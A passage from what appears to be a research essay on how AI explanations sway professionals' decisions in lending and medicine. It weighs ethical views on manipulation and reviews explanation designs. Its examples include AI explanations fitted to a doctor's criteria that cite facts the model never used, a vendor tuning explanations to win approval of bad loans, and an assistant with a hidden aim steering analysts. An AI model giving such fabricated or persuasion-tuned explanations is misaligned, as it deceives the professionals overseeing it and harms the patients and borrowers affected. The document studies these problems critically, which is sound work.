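Their own small example translates easily to lending. A lender's usual handling of struggling borrowers earns \$500 per client. An AI has a better plan with two steps, which are to move the borrower to a flexible credit line and, three months later, to cut the limit. Both steps together earn \$550. But officers aren't used to the second step, and a credit line whose limit nobody cuts loses \$450. If officers follow each step half the time, independently, the average is

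$$0.5\times 500 + 0.25\times 550 + 0.25\times(-450) = 275$$

The AI's plan contains the best decision at every step, but recommending it nearly halves the lender's earnings. Even officers who follow 90% of the steps earn only \$455. The plan beats the usual practice only when officers follow more than 95% of the steps, so below that level the best advice is to keep to the usual practice.

Explanations can raise $\theta$. If officers follow 20% of the steps, the lender earns \$350 per client. An explanation that raises this to 45% cuts earnings to \$275, even though every recommendation is right and officers follow more of them. Scoring each decision separately would make the explanation look like a success.

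Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give an example in which partial adherence helps, because the person's habits correct a flaw in the algorithm's plan. They cite field evidence that suggests partial adherence is common. In one experiment, a retailer's merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8%. In a study of Alibaba's warehouses, workers often rejected the box sizes that an algorithm proposed. Changing the proposals for orders they were likely to override reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

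The basic model assumes $\theta$ is fixed, whatever the algorithm recommends and however it explains the recommendation. Extensions let $\theta$ vary with the situation and the action, but a professional who learned that the system was adjusting its advice might change how often she followed it. Adjusting the advice also creates a problem for explanations. A faithful explanation would have to be something like "I recommend the usual approach because you probably wouldn't finish the better one." An explanation that praised the usual approach on its merits would be plausible but false.

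### How well do the assumptions hold?

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender commits to a rule. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) explains that the sender chooses the rule, and the receiver sees it, before a case arises. A school with a published grading policy fits this assumption well.

AI systems only partly meet the commitment assumption. A deployed model applies the same trained rule to every file, which is a stronger commitment than most human persuaders can make. But the officer rarely sees the rule, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. Frechette (2017) describes a laboratory experiment on this problem, in which the sender's message follows the announced rule only with a set probability. Otherwise, the sender can secretly revise the message after learning the facts.

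In the loan example, a vendor that could revise its explanations would favour every application. Suppose it sticks to its announced rule 80% of the time. If it announces that it will favour only 20 bad applications, the officer allows for revisions and expects about 30, so she still approves 60 loans. But if the vendor sticks to the rule less than 4/7 of the time, she denies every loan, even if it announces that it will favour no bad applications. A rational officer would therefore stop relying on the explanations suddenly rather than gradually. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no sender with less commitment can gain more than a fully committed one, so in this example the vendor can persuade a rational officer to approve at most 60% of applications.

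Knowing the sender's aims matters most when the rule is hidden, because the officer then has to guess the rule from those aims. Suppose she thinks the system is neutral and that, in every 100 applications, it favours the 30 good ones and only 7 bad ones, by mistake. She would think a favoured loan had an 81% chance of being good, so the vendor could favour all 100 and she would approve them. Anthropic's analysts, who didn't know their assistant's aim, were closer to this officer than to the one in the theory. The officer could still detect the problem years before the borrowers default by counting the favourable explanations, since she expects only 37 in every 100.

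A rational reader also never turns down free information, but Chan's participants, playing loan officers, often declined to see the explanation. And people don't always update their beliefs correctly when they do see information. Li and colleagues cite the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues as professionals who gave AI predictions too little weight, while the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment gave them too much.

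### When readers take fluency for evidence

Suppose the loan officer knows the vendor's rule but is also swayed by good writing. Each time she reads a favourable explanation, she multiplies the odds that the loan is good by $k$. If $k$ is above 1, she is treating fluency as evidence. If it is below 1, she distrusts polished text. With $b$ as the share of bad loans that the vendor favours, she approves when

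$$k\times\frac{0.3}{0.7\,b} \ge 1$$

A vendor that knows $k$ will favour $30k$ bad loans in every 100 applications, up to all 70.

| How she reads a favourable explanation | Bad loans favoured | Loans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees none | – | 0 | 70 |
| Distrusts it ($k$ = 0.8) | 24 | 54 | 76 |
| Updates correctly ($k$ = 1) | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Is somewhat swayed ($k$ = 1.5) | 45 | 75 | 55 |
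| Is strongly swayed ($k$ = 7/3) | 70 | 100 | 30 |

An officer who updates correctly can't do worse on average with explanations than without them, but an officer who is swayed by fluency can. In the last row, the explanations carry no information, and the vendor no longer needs commitment because she will approve even if it favours everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason.

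In the second row, an officer who is slightly too sceptical makes better decisions than a perfectly rational one, because the vendor has to give her better information to win her approval. This happens only if the vendor knows about her scepticism. If the vendor used the rule designed for a rational officer, she would deny everything and be right 70 times.

Researchers could look for this effect by asking readers for probabilities as well as decisions. In the fourth row, the officer believes that 75 loans each have a 50% chance of being good and that the rest have no chance. Her average belief is therefore 37.5%, although only 30% of the loans are good. If she had started with an accurate belief and updated it correctly, her average would be 30%.

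Fluent writing also changes what the doctor model predicts. The doctor who saw the AI's reasons and put the chance of disease at 40% kept her diagnosis. If fluent writing multiplies the odds she assigns to disease by 1.5, her estimate rises to 50% and she switches. She then switches as often when she sees the reasons as when they are hidden, so seeing them no longer makes her more accurate.

The MIT Solve experiment fits this version better than the original, because GPT-4's rationales swayed screeners on matters of opinion but not on factual criteria. Rational readers should have found arguments about how to weigh familiar facts less persuasive than factual ones. However, the screeners already agreed with most of the factual rejections before they saw a rationale.

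Other field evidence suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues cite a hospital study in which adherence to recommendations for anti-rejection drugs was higher without explanations, and a study in which people complied more with an opaque inventory algorithm than with an interpretable one that performed about as well. Professionals may find it easier to find fault with a simple rule or a list of factors than with a polished argument. An experiment could test this by giving one group a bare list of reasons and another group the same reasons in polished prose.

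## When is influence on a professional's decision appropriate?

The vendor in the loan example changed 60 of the officer's decisions. It told her nothing false, but her decisions did not become more accurate. People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether the vendor did anything wrong, because they have different views of what makes influence on a professional appropriate.

There are four main views. On the outcome view, influence is good when it improves decisions. On the reasons view, it is legitimate only when it works through evidence that the professional can assess. On the responsibility view, the person responsible for a decision must be able to identify and contest what influenced it. On the affected-party view, the standard is the interests of the patient or borrower, not the professional's comfort or the deployer's profit. Someone can hold more than one of these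 views, but they sometimes conflict.

### Three biopsies

Guo and colleagues' example of a decision task is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Here are three invented versions of that decision. In each, the doctor is inclined to wait, an AI recommends a biopsy of a spot on the patient's lung, and its explanation changes her mind.

In the growth case, the display circles the spot in red and shows that it has doubled in size since last year. The AI based its recommendation on that growth. The patient has cancer, and the biopsy catches it early.

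In the scar case, the display looks just as striking, and it is just as faithful, because the AI did react to apparent growth. But the spot is an old scar that only seems to have grown because the hospital took the two scans at different angles, so the needle punctures the patient's lung with no benefit.

In the texture case, the AI based its recommendation on a faint texture around the spot. The doctor thinks such textures mean nothing and would have ignored a recommendation based on one. But the developers have tailored the explanations to each doctor's criteria, so the display cites the size of the spot and the patient's years of smoking. Both facts are true, but neither affected the recommendation. The patient has cancer, and the biopsy detects it.

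### Better decisions

The argument for the outcome view is that the doctor consults the AI for the patient's sake, and the patient needs the right decision. By Guo and colleagues' measure of behavioural value, an explanation that doesn't change the decision has no value, even if doctors like it. This standard is hard to meet. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. It found that providing explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions.

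A supporter of this view can't approve of the growth case and reject the scar case, because nobody can tell them apart when the doctor reads the display. She has to judge the practice of showing such explanations across all patients. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by $g$ points when the AI is right and lower it by $l$ points when the AI is wrong, and that a point lost does $k$ times as much harm as a point gained does good. If the AI is right a share $\mu$ of the time, explanations are worth showing when

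$$\mu\,g > (1-\mu)\,k\,l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \mu > \frac{k\,l}{g + k\,l}$$

For the medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues, $g$ was 6.3 and $l$ was 4.9. If both kinds of change matter equally, the AI has to be right more than 44% of the time, assuming that the two effects would stay the same at other levels of accuracy. If the harm counts four times as much ($k = 4$), the AI has to be right more than 76% of the time, and the one in that study was right only about 73% of the time. So the outcome view also depends on a value judgement about $k$.

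The texture case is the main problem for this view. The display misled the doctor about the AI, but the patient is better off, so by this standard nothing went wrong. The weights that Li and Yin invented to steer people to better answers would be acceptable too.

A supporter of the outcome view can reply that the deception may have other bad outcomes. A doctor who finds out that a display was made up may stop trusting genuine ones. Doctors who never hear about the texture can't learn to look for it. And if the hospital buys a new scanner on which textures look different, the AI's advice will get worse and nobody will find the cause in the records, which list only size and smoking. These harms probably make routine fabrication a bad policy. But none of them has to occur, and if none did, a consistent supporter of the outcome view would have to accept the deception.

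Explanations that leave the doctor's decision unchanged can also have value when more outcomes are counted, because some may improve another person's decision. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to a simulated audit, in which an LLM stood in for a person judging whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Showing the LLM the model's five most important internal features raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

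### Reasons she can assess

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, in contrast to offering someone reasons they can evaluate. You can take into account that someone is trying to sway you only if you know about it.

Susser and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the texture case. Your friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight. Without telling you, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. You agree that this is the better decision, and the articles may well be accurate, but Susser and colleagues still count it as manipulation because your friends influenced you covertly. Similarly, the doctor read true facts and reached a good decision without knowing that the developers had picked those facts because they would persuade her.

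*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) argues that the deeper harm of manipulation is to a person's autonomy. That argument is weaker for professionals than for consumers. The doctor is deciding about a patient's lung, and few people would say she has a right to decide badly. A better argument is that patients and colleagues rely on her judgment as a separate check on the AI, and her judgment is no longer separate if the AI's developers can steer it without her noticing.

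Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) points out that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though the target usually sees what is going on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation and leaves open whether it is necessary or sufficient.

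The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on the target's mistakes. In a 1996 paper, he described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. For example, beliefs should be true, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. In 2025, he generalised this to influence that works by inducing a mistake. His account helps distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of vividness. A red circle around a growing spot on a scan is acceptable because it draws attention to what matters most, but a red circle around something alarming and irrelevant would be objectionable.

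In the texture case, the doctor falsely comes to believe that the AI's recommendation rests on size and smoking. Noggle could object because the belief is false, and Susser and colleagues could object because the influence is hidden. If the developers add a label such as "adjusted to match your criteria", the influence is no longer hidden, but Noggle could still object if the doctor ends up with a false belief about the basis for this patient's recommendation.

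The scar case looks more innocent. A colleague who misread the two scans and argued for a biopsy would have made an honest mistake, which nobody would call manipulation. The developers may be less innocent than that colleague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that people can manipulate others without wanting to mislead them, if they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to those they influence. Developers fit that description if they tune explanations until doctors comply and never check whether doctors can still spot wrong advice. If the developers arrived at the red circle this way, the growth case is suspect as well.

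A more basic difficulty is that professionals may not be assessing the evidence at all. The experiments on clinicians suggested this, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation sway clinicians without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. If the red circle sways the doctor just as much when the spot is a scar, it is hard to argue that she is responding to reasons. The circle is then what the philosopher Claudia Mills calls a "causal lever". A strict version of the reasons view might therefore rule out most explanations now in use.

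A single case can't show whether an explanation's influence is appropriate, because good evidence sometimes misleads careful people. A fairer test is whether doctors with enough time and access to the scans catch more errors with the explanation than without it. The answer may depend on who reads the explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay participants were more prone to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. The same explanation could therefore be an appropriate influence on a specialist but not on a novice.

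Others object that doctors don't need reasons from an AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including the claim that accuracy is necessary and sufficient for using clinical AI responsibly. But a track record is also evidence, so this claim threatens the reasons view less than it seems to. If a doctor follows an unexplained recommendation because trials found the AI reliable for patients like hers, she has a reason she can assess. Guo and colleagues make a related point against Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations aid decisions only if people can use them to verify the recommendation. A summary of the AI's accuracy can't verify its recommendation for a particular patient, but it can help a doctor judge when to rely on her own knowledge. The reasons view therefore allows an AI to give no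 explanation, but not to make one up.

### Someone has to answer for it

*Artificial intelligence in health care* sets out two conditions for moral responsibility that many philosophers accept and that date back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the decision, and she must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Failing either condition excuses her, unless she failed it through her own recklessness or negligence. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adds that a clinician can't transfer her accountability to an AI, because an AI can't make ethical judgements. The responsibility view follows fairly directly from these claims. If the doctor has to answer for the biopsy and can't pass the blame to the software, the hospital has to let her see and challenge what the software contributed.

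Coeckelbergh (2019) makes a relational argument for explainability in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. The people a professional answers to may demand reasons for a decision, so she needs to understand it for their sake as well as her own.

The scar case does better on this view than one might expect because, although the patient was harmed, the doctor could have compared the scans and questioned the growth. The hospital can also find out afterwards what went wrong and change how it takes scans. In the texture case, the doctor can't question the texture because she has never heard of it. If a colleague asks about the biopsy, she will defend it by saying that the spot was large, the patient smoked and the AI gave the same reasons, but she can't accurately explain how she reached the decision.

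But the doctor may not be the right person to hold responsible. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* describes clinical recommendations as the joint product of algorithms, professionals, institutions, developers and regulators, which spreads responsibility among many people. Professionals may also be bad at identifying what influenced them. Few of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment, for instance, named the AI as a source of their reasoning. An explanation can also make someone look more responsible than she was. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that omits a vehicle's delayed braking system and so shifts blame away from the AI. A hospital could similarly point to the red circle and claim that a doctor who had only forty seconds had everything she needed.

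The natural reply is that each party is accountable for what it controlled. Developers who fit explanations to doctors' criteria are accountable for doing so, and the hospital is accountable for giving the doctor forty seconds. This seems right, but it changes the view from a condition on what one doctor can see and contest to a condition on how a whole organisation divides its duties.

### The patient and the borrower

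Professionals have authority over other people's lives for those people's benefit. *Transparency* (2017) lists goals an explanation can have, including making users comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system. When the user is a clinician, continued use benefits patients only if the system is good for them.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) identifies three conditions under which society expects a decision-maker to explain a decision. The decision must affect someone else, there must be something useful to do with the explanation, and some part of the process must conflict with what people expected. An unexpected loan denial to a borrower with a steady income meets all three. Participants quoted in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) saw practical value in explanations. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American participant, and another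 noted that an explanation might show you that you have no reason to appeal.

An explanation can therefore matter to a borrower even if it changed nothing for the loan officer. This also affects how the texture case applies to lending. Suppose an AI recommends denying a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation shows the officer his debts, which she cares about more. He would have defaulted, so the denial was correct. But if he appeals, he will argue about his debts rather than his postcode. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a similar case, in which a bank attributes decisions to insufficient income although income has no effect on the AI's output. A cancer patient has less need to know the AI's reasons once the biopsy has found the tumour, and might be glad that the developers misled her doctor. Supporters of the affected-party view may therefore accept a technique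 in one field and reject it in another, depending on whether the affected person has to act on the reasons.

It is hard to judge when influence is appropriate because these decisions affect many people, who want different things. A biopsy for one patient means a longer wait for another. A borrower may badly want a loan that will ruin him. One approach is to ask which rules patients or borrowers would accept before they knew which case would be theirs. They would probably accept honest explanations that sometimes mislead doctors, if these did more good than harm overall. I don't think we can assume they would accept invented explanations, since a hospital that is willing to deceive its doctors might deceive its patients too. Yang and colleagues' acceptability ratings came from the people deciding, not the people affected, so they don't show which rules patients or borrowers would accept.

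### Where the positions part

| Position | Growth case | Scar case | Texture case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Good, if such explanations help on balance | An acceptable cost, on the same condition | Good, unless later costs are larger |
| Reasons | Legitimate, if she can assess the growth | An honest mistake, on the same condition | Illegitimate |
| Responsibility | Appropriate | Harmful, but appropriate if she could contest it | Inappropriate |
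| Affected party | Good | Acceptable, if patients would accept the risk | Depends on whether they need the true reasons |

Most of the disagreement is about the texture case. If the display had honestly told the doctor about the texture, she would have dismissed the recommendation and missed the cancer. Anyone who sides with the doctor and rejects the fitted explanation has to say what should happen to the patient in that situation.

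The developers could also have told the doctor that the AI was reacting to the texture, and that 80 of the last 100 patients with this texture had cancer. That explanation is honest and she could assess it. It might well have changed her mind, and it would have taught her something for the next patient. A real conflict remains only when a dishonest explanation works and an honest one doesn't. Nobody knows how often that happens, but an experiment could compare the two directly.

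### Professionals were never free of persuasion

Colleagues, guidelines and drug company sales representatives all influence doctors' decisions, and doctors influence their patients' decisions. In *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, many physicians described nudging as an inevitable part of communication. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites a paper by Zerilli and colleagues on whether there is a double standard in the transparency we expect of algorithms and of people. If we tolerate sales representatives influencing doctors, it seems arbitrary to object to an AI explanation because it is displayed persuasively.

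The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but a passenger on the way to a job interview still isn't entitled to shove a rival out of the door.

Companies can pay to influence doctors through the software they use, as a case from before modern chatbots shows. Practice Fusion made electronic health records software for doctors. According to HHS OIG's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay \$145 Million* (2020), a notice from the US health department's inspector general, the company admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay \$145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies paid for alerts in the software and helped set the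 criteria for when doctors would see them. One opioid company paid about \$1 million. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

The system generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. A sales representative who saw eight doctors a day, 250 days a year, would make 80,000 visits in a 40-year career, so almost 2,900 representatives would have to work full careers to make as many visits as the system generated alerts. One alert surely influences a doctor much less than one visit does, but the comparison gives an idea of the system's reach.

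The doctors also had no way to know who was behind the alerts. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which explains quite well how the alerts differ from a sales visit. A doctor knows who pays a sales representative and can discount what the representative says. The Department of Justice said in its statement on the case that it expects honesty from a vendor that claims to provide unbiased medical information. The effects of preference tuning can be even harder to discount, because it can bias explanations without anyone paying for it or even intending it.

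Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading AI explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones. This suggests that good arguments may not win when they come from an AI, even though they often do between colleagues.

When professionals rely on the same AI system, their errors tend to fall on the same cases. If two doctors each misread one scan in ten independently, both are wrong about one patient in a hundred, which is why second opinions are useful. If the system's explanations mislead both doctors about the same patients, both could be wrong about as many as one in ten. A bad guideline has the same effect, but it is public, so any expert can criticize it in print. Explanations fitted to each reader are harder to criticize, because two doctors who discuss a case may have seen different reasons for the same advice.

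None of this makes AI explanations inherently worse than other kinds of persuasion. Practice Fusion's alerts were wrong for reasons unrelated to AI, and software has an advantage over a sales visit because it can record what it showed to whom. The comparison supports stricter standards for some existing persuaders more than it supports looser standards for AI.

### When nobody can say what the right answer was

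Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This standard works only where there is a right answer. Guo and colleagues make this a requirement of their framework, which applies when the true state of the world can be defined. For the biopsy, that state is whether the patient has the disease. When a judge decides whether a start-up deserves their time, it is hard to say what the true state would be.

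Even the biopsy has a right decision only after someone has settled a question of value. Guo and colleagues give a biopsy that finds disease a value of 1, a needless biopsy a value of 0, and no biopsy a value of $\epsilon$, somewhere in between. If the chance of disease is $p$, the expected value of a biopsy is

$$p\times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p$$

so the doctor should order one when $p$ is greater than $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ at 0.5 for demonstration. Now take a patient with a 30% chance of cancer. If she dreads cancer far more than needles, her $\epsilon$ might be 0.2, and the biopsy is right. If she is frail and a punctured lung could kill her, it might be 0.4, and waiting is right. The doctor and the AI could agree completely about the 30% and still disagree about the biopsy. A persuasive explanation that gets every such patient a biopsy has in effect chosen $\epsilon$ for all of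 them. On the affected-party view, that choice belongs to the patient.

When nobody knows the exact value of a quantity such as $\epsilon$, Guo and colleagues suggest analysing a range of values. If an explanation helps doctors at every $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.4, a hospital can use it without deciding which value is correct.

Profit and fairness are harder to reconcile in this way. Suppose a loan officer can fund only one of two applicants, with the same payoffs as before (\$1,000 earned on a repaid loan, \$2,000 lost on a default). The AI recommends the man, with a 5% risk of default, over the woman, with a 10% risk. His loan would earn \$850 on average and hers \$700. The explanation shows that the AI marked her down for being a woman, and the officer overrides it, as many of Chan's participants did in a similar situation.

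The officer might be disputing a fact. If the AI is wrong about women and the applicant's true risk is also 5%, the override costs nothing, and the explanation has exposed a mistake. But if the 10% is accurate, the override costs the lender \$150. Whether the officer then failed to rely on good advice or properly refused to discriminate depends on whether fair treatment is worth more than \$150, and more repayment data can't settle that. Discrimination law may leave the lender no choice, but then the law has set the standard, and appropriate reliance only measures whether the officer met it.

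The reasons and responsibility views are more useful here because they can be applied even when there is no right answer. A reviewer can still ask whether the officer understood what the AI had done and whether she could explain why she did something different.

### What they agree on

People who hold different views can accept several of the same conditions. One is that an explanation should report what actually led to the recommendation, or make clear that it is something else, such as a list of facts the doctor may find relevant. The reasons and responsibility views require this directly. Borrowers need it whenever they have to act on the reasons, and on the outcome view it is usually the safer policy in the long run.

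Someone also has to check that explanations help professionals reject wrong advice, rather than only making them accept more advice, right or wrong. A deployer who skips that check can't claim that the explanations improve outcomes, and on Klenk's account may be manipulating people through carelessness. The professional, or someone acting for her, should know what the developers tuned the explanations to achieve. Where a decision depends on values, it should be clear whose values they are.

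Philosophers still disagree about whether a deception that reliably helps patients is ever acceptable. Few think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, so even a supporter of the reasons view might allow it to prevent a disaster. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, the texture case depends on whether the doctor has a right to know what influenced the AI's output, or whether only the patient's right to good care counts. Someone who denies the doctor that right will find it hard to say what was wrong with the biopsy.

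## Which designs and rules keep the influence appropriate?

Most explanations that researchers have tested made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Several designs try to get people to accept right advice without also accepting wrong advice, by changing what an explanation contains, when it appears, or whether the AI gives advice at all. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on online participants, so the results are weaker evidence about professionals.

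### Answering the choice she was about to make

When an AI recommends denying a loan application that an officer was about to approve, she needs to know why its recommendation differs from her decision, not every reason for denial. A contrastive explanation shows her this by comparing the AI's recommendation with an alternative, ideally the one she had in mind.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that compares the AI's answer with the other answer people are most likely to give. A model trained on choices that laypeople made without help predicts this alternative, so the reader doesn't have to enter it. The system compares the two options on each criterion, using weights learned from an expert's choices, and keeps only the criteria on which they differ. GPT-4 turns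 the result into text.

The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons for choosing it, including Natalie's fitness level and her enjoyment of group activities. The contrastive explanation stated that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates improves flexibility more.

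The 628 online participants in the US did five cases alone, 14 with the help assigned to their group, and then five more alone. On the last five, after adjusting for starting scores, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for ordinary explanations and 32% for no AI. The comparison with the no-AI group may overstate the benefit of explanations, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with AI help but didn't apply that rule to people working alone. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

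Participants learned more about exercise from contrastive explanations, but they were no better at catching the AI's mistakes. They followed 58% of wrong recommendations with either kind of explanation, and their accuracy with the AI was also about the same (56% and 58%). Mistakes were hard to catch in this test because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too. A loan decision has only two options, so the alternative would be right whenever the AI was wrong.

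Contrastive explanations rely on a model of the reader, as did the adjusted explanations that Yang and colleagues tested. Those adjustments hid disagreements between the AI and the reader, whereas a contrastive explanation shows the reader where they disagree. If she also learns from it, she becomes better at checking the AI. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only within a single session, so the learning may not last.

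### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI can also leave out the recommendation and show evidence for and against each answer the person chooses to explore. Miller proposed this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for skin cancer diagnoses.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate how strongly each fact counts for or against a hypothesis:

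$$\operatorname{woe}(h\mid x_i)=\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid h)}{P(x_i\mid \bar h)}$$

The weight of evidence (woe) compares how common a fact $x_i$ is when the hypothesis $h$ is true with how common it is when $h$ is false ($\bar h$). A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

Suppose that 20% of a lender's applicants default. A missed payment is four times as common among defaulters as among other borrowers, a sudden jump in debt is three times as common, and large savings are half as common. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios: +1.39, +1.10 and −0.69. If the facts are independent, an applicant with all three has a total weight of 1.79, which multiplies the odds of default by six and raises the probability from 20% to 60%. If the loan officer knows that the new debt paid for a house renovation, she can set the weight for debt to zero, and the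 probability falls to 33%. Le and colleagues suggest this kind of adjustment for facts that a professional considers irrelevant.

In a test of the approach, 302 online participants judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's, including when they could not see the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Difference |
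|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Evidence for the AI's answer, with the answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence for and against every answer | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

People who saw evidence on every answer were much better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they missed some good advice. Compared with the ordinary recommendation, this display lowered their accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI was right and raised it by at most 20.6 points when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the display would make them less accurate overall once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

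Evidence shown without a recommendation can also mislead people. In a follow-up study with 95 other participants, the evidence for one house pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone who saw evidence on all three answers chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from the framework. In the experiment, 375 online participants in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. One group could click buttons to see the evidence for and against. The other groups saw the evidence automatically, a recommendation, both or neither. Scores were the average squared error of the estimates, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The group with only a recommendation had the best average (0.173) and the group with buttons had the worst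 (0.230), but the differences could be due to chance.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample, or 75%, which is close to the accuracy at which the gains and losses in the house-price study would cancel out. Participants also had to ask for the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 who had buttons opened it in every round. A loan officer with a queue of applications might open it less often.

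### Judging before seeing the AI

Another approach is to make the professional record her own decision before she sees the AI's. She can then compare the two, and the AI's answer can't shape her first impression of the case.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, according to Le and colleagues' review of earlier work. But radiologists who judged X-rays first became less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Like Spillner and colleagues' participants, they may have become attached to their first answers.

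The benefit of deciding first also depends on what the AI shows afterwards. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, one group chose an exercise, then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. This group followed 59% of wrong recommendations, about the same as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at the person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit. The group also felt less competent and less in control than people who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding.

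The AI could comment on a loan officer's reasoning instead of arguing for its own choice. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people with varying expertise to write down why they wanted to change an investment portfolio, and an LLM inserted feedback into their text. The participants also used an AI that simply recommended funds. Feedback on their reasoning led to slightly better outcomes, while recommendations took less effort to use and gave them more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. The study is too small to settle which approach works better. For a loan officer, the feedback would add little paperwork because she already has to document her reasons.

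### Advising only some of the time

An AI could withhold advice on cases it is likely to get wrong. This is called abstention, and it should make the remaining advice more reliable. It might also change how people treat that advice.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 online participants who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice with an explanation, and could then change their choice. One group got advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both got advice.

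The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The 115 participants with the highest ratings count as experts in the study, but they didn't have to be professionals. These experts accepted 53.3% of recommendations when the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% when it hadn't. Everyone else accepted 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

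Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from accepting less advice over time when they started with a poor answer. On these decisions, those who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. The decline without abstention is uncertain because it fell just short of statistical significance.

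Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own view. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this reduction explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

Higher acceptance isn't necessarily a better result. The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so the study can't show whether abstention also makes people follow bad advice. Each decision also had two equally good options, and switching from one to the other counted as acceptance even though the decision was no better. An exploratory analysis suggests that self-rated experts' final answers became more accurate, but this gain depends on the advice being right.

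The experiment also withheld advice at random, although participants read that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial. This let the researchers study how people react to gaps in the advice, separately from any improvement in its quality. A real system would abstain mainly on the cases that are hardest for it, which are often hard for people too. Banerjee and colleagues object that when a system decides the easy cases and hands over the rest, a doctor may accept its decisions too readily and then get no help where she most needs it. They propose that the system instead give guidance on every case without recommending a decision.

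### Different tasks, different help

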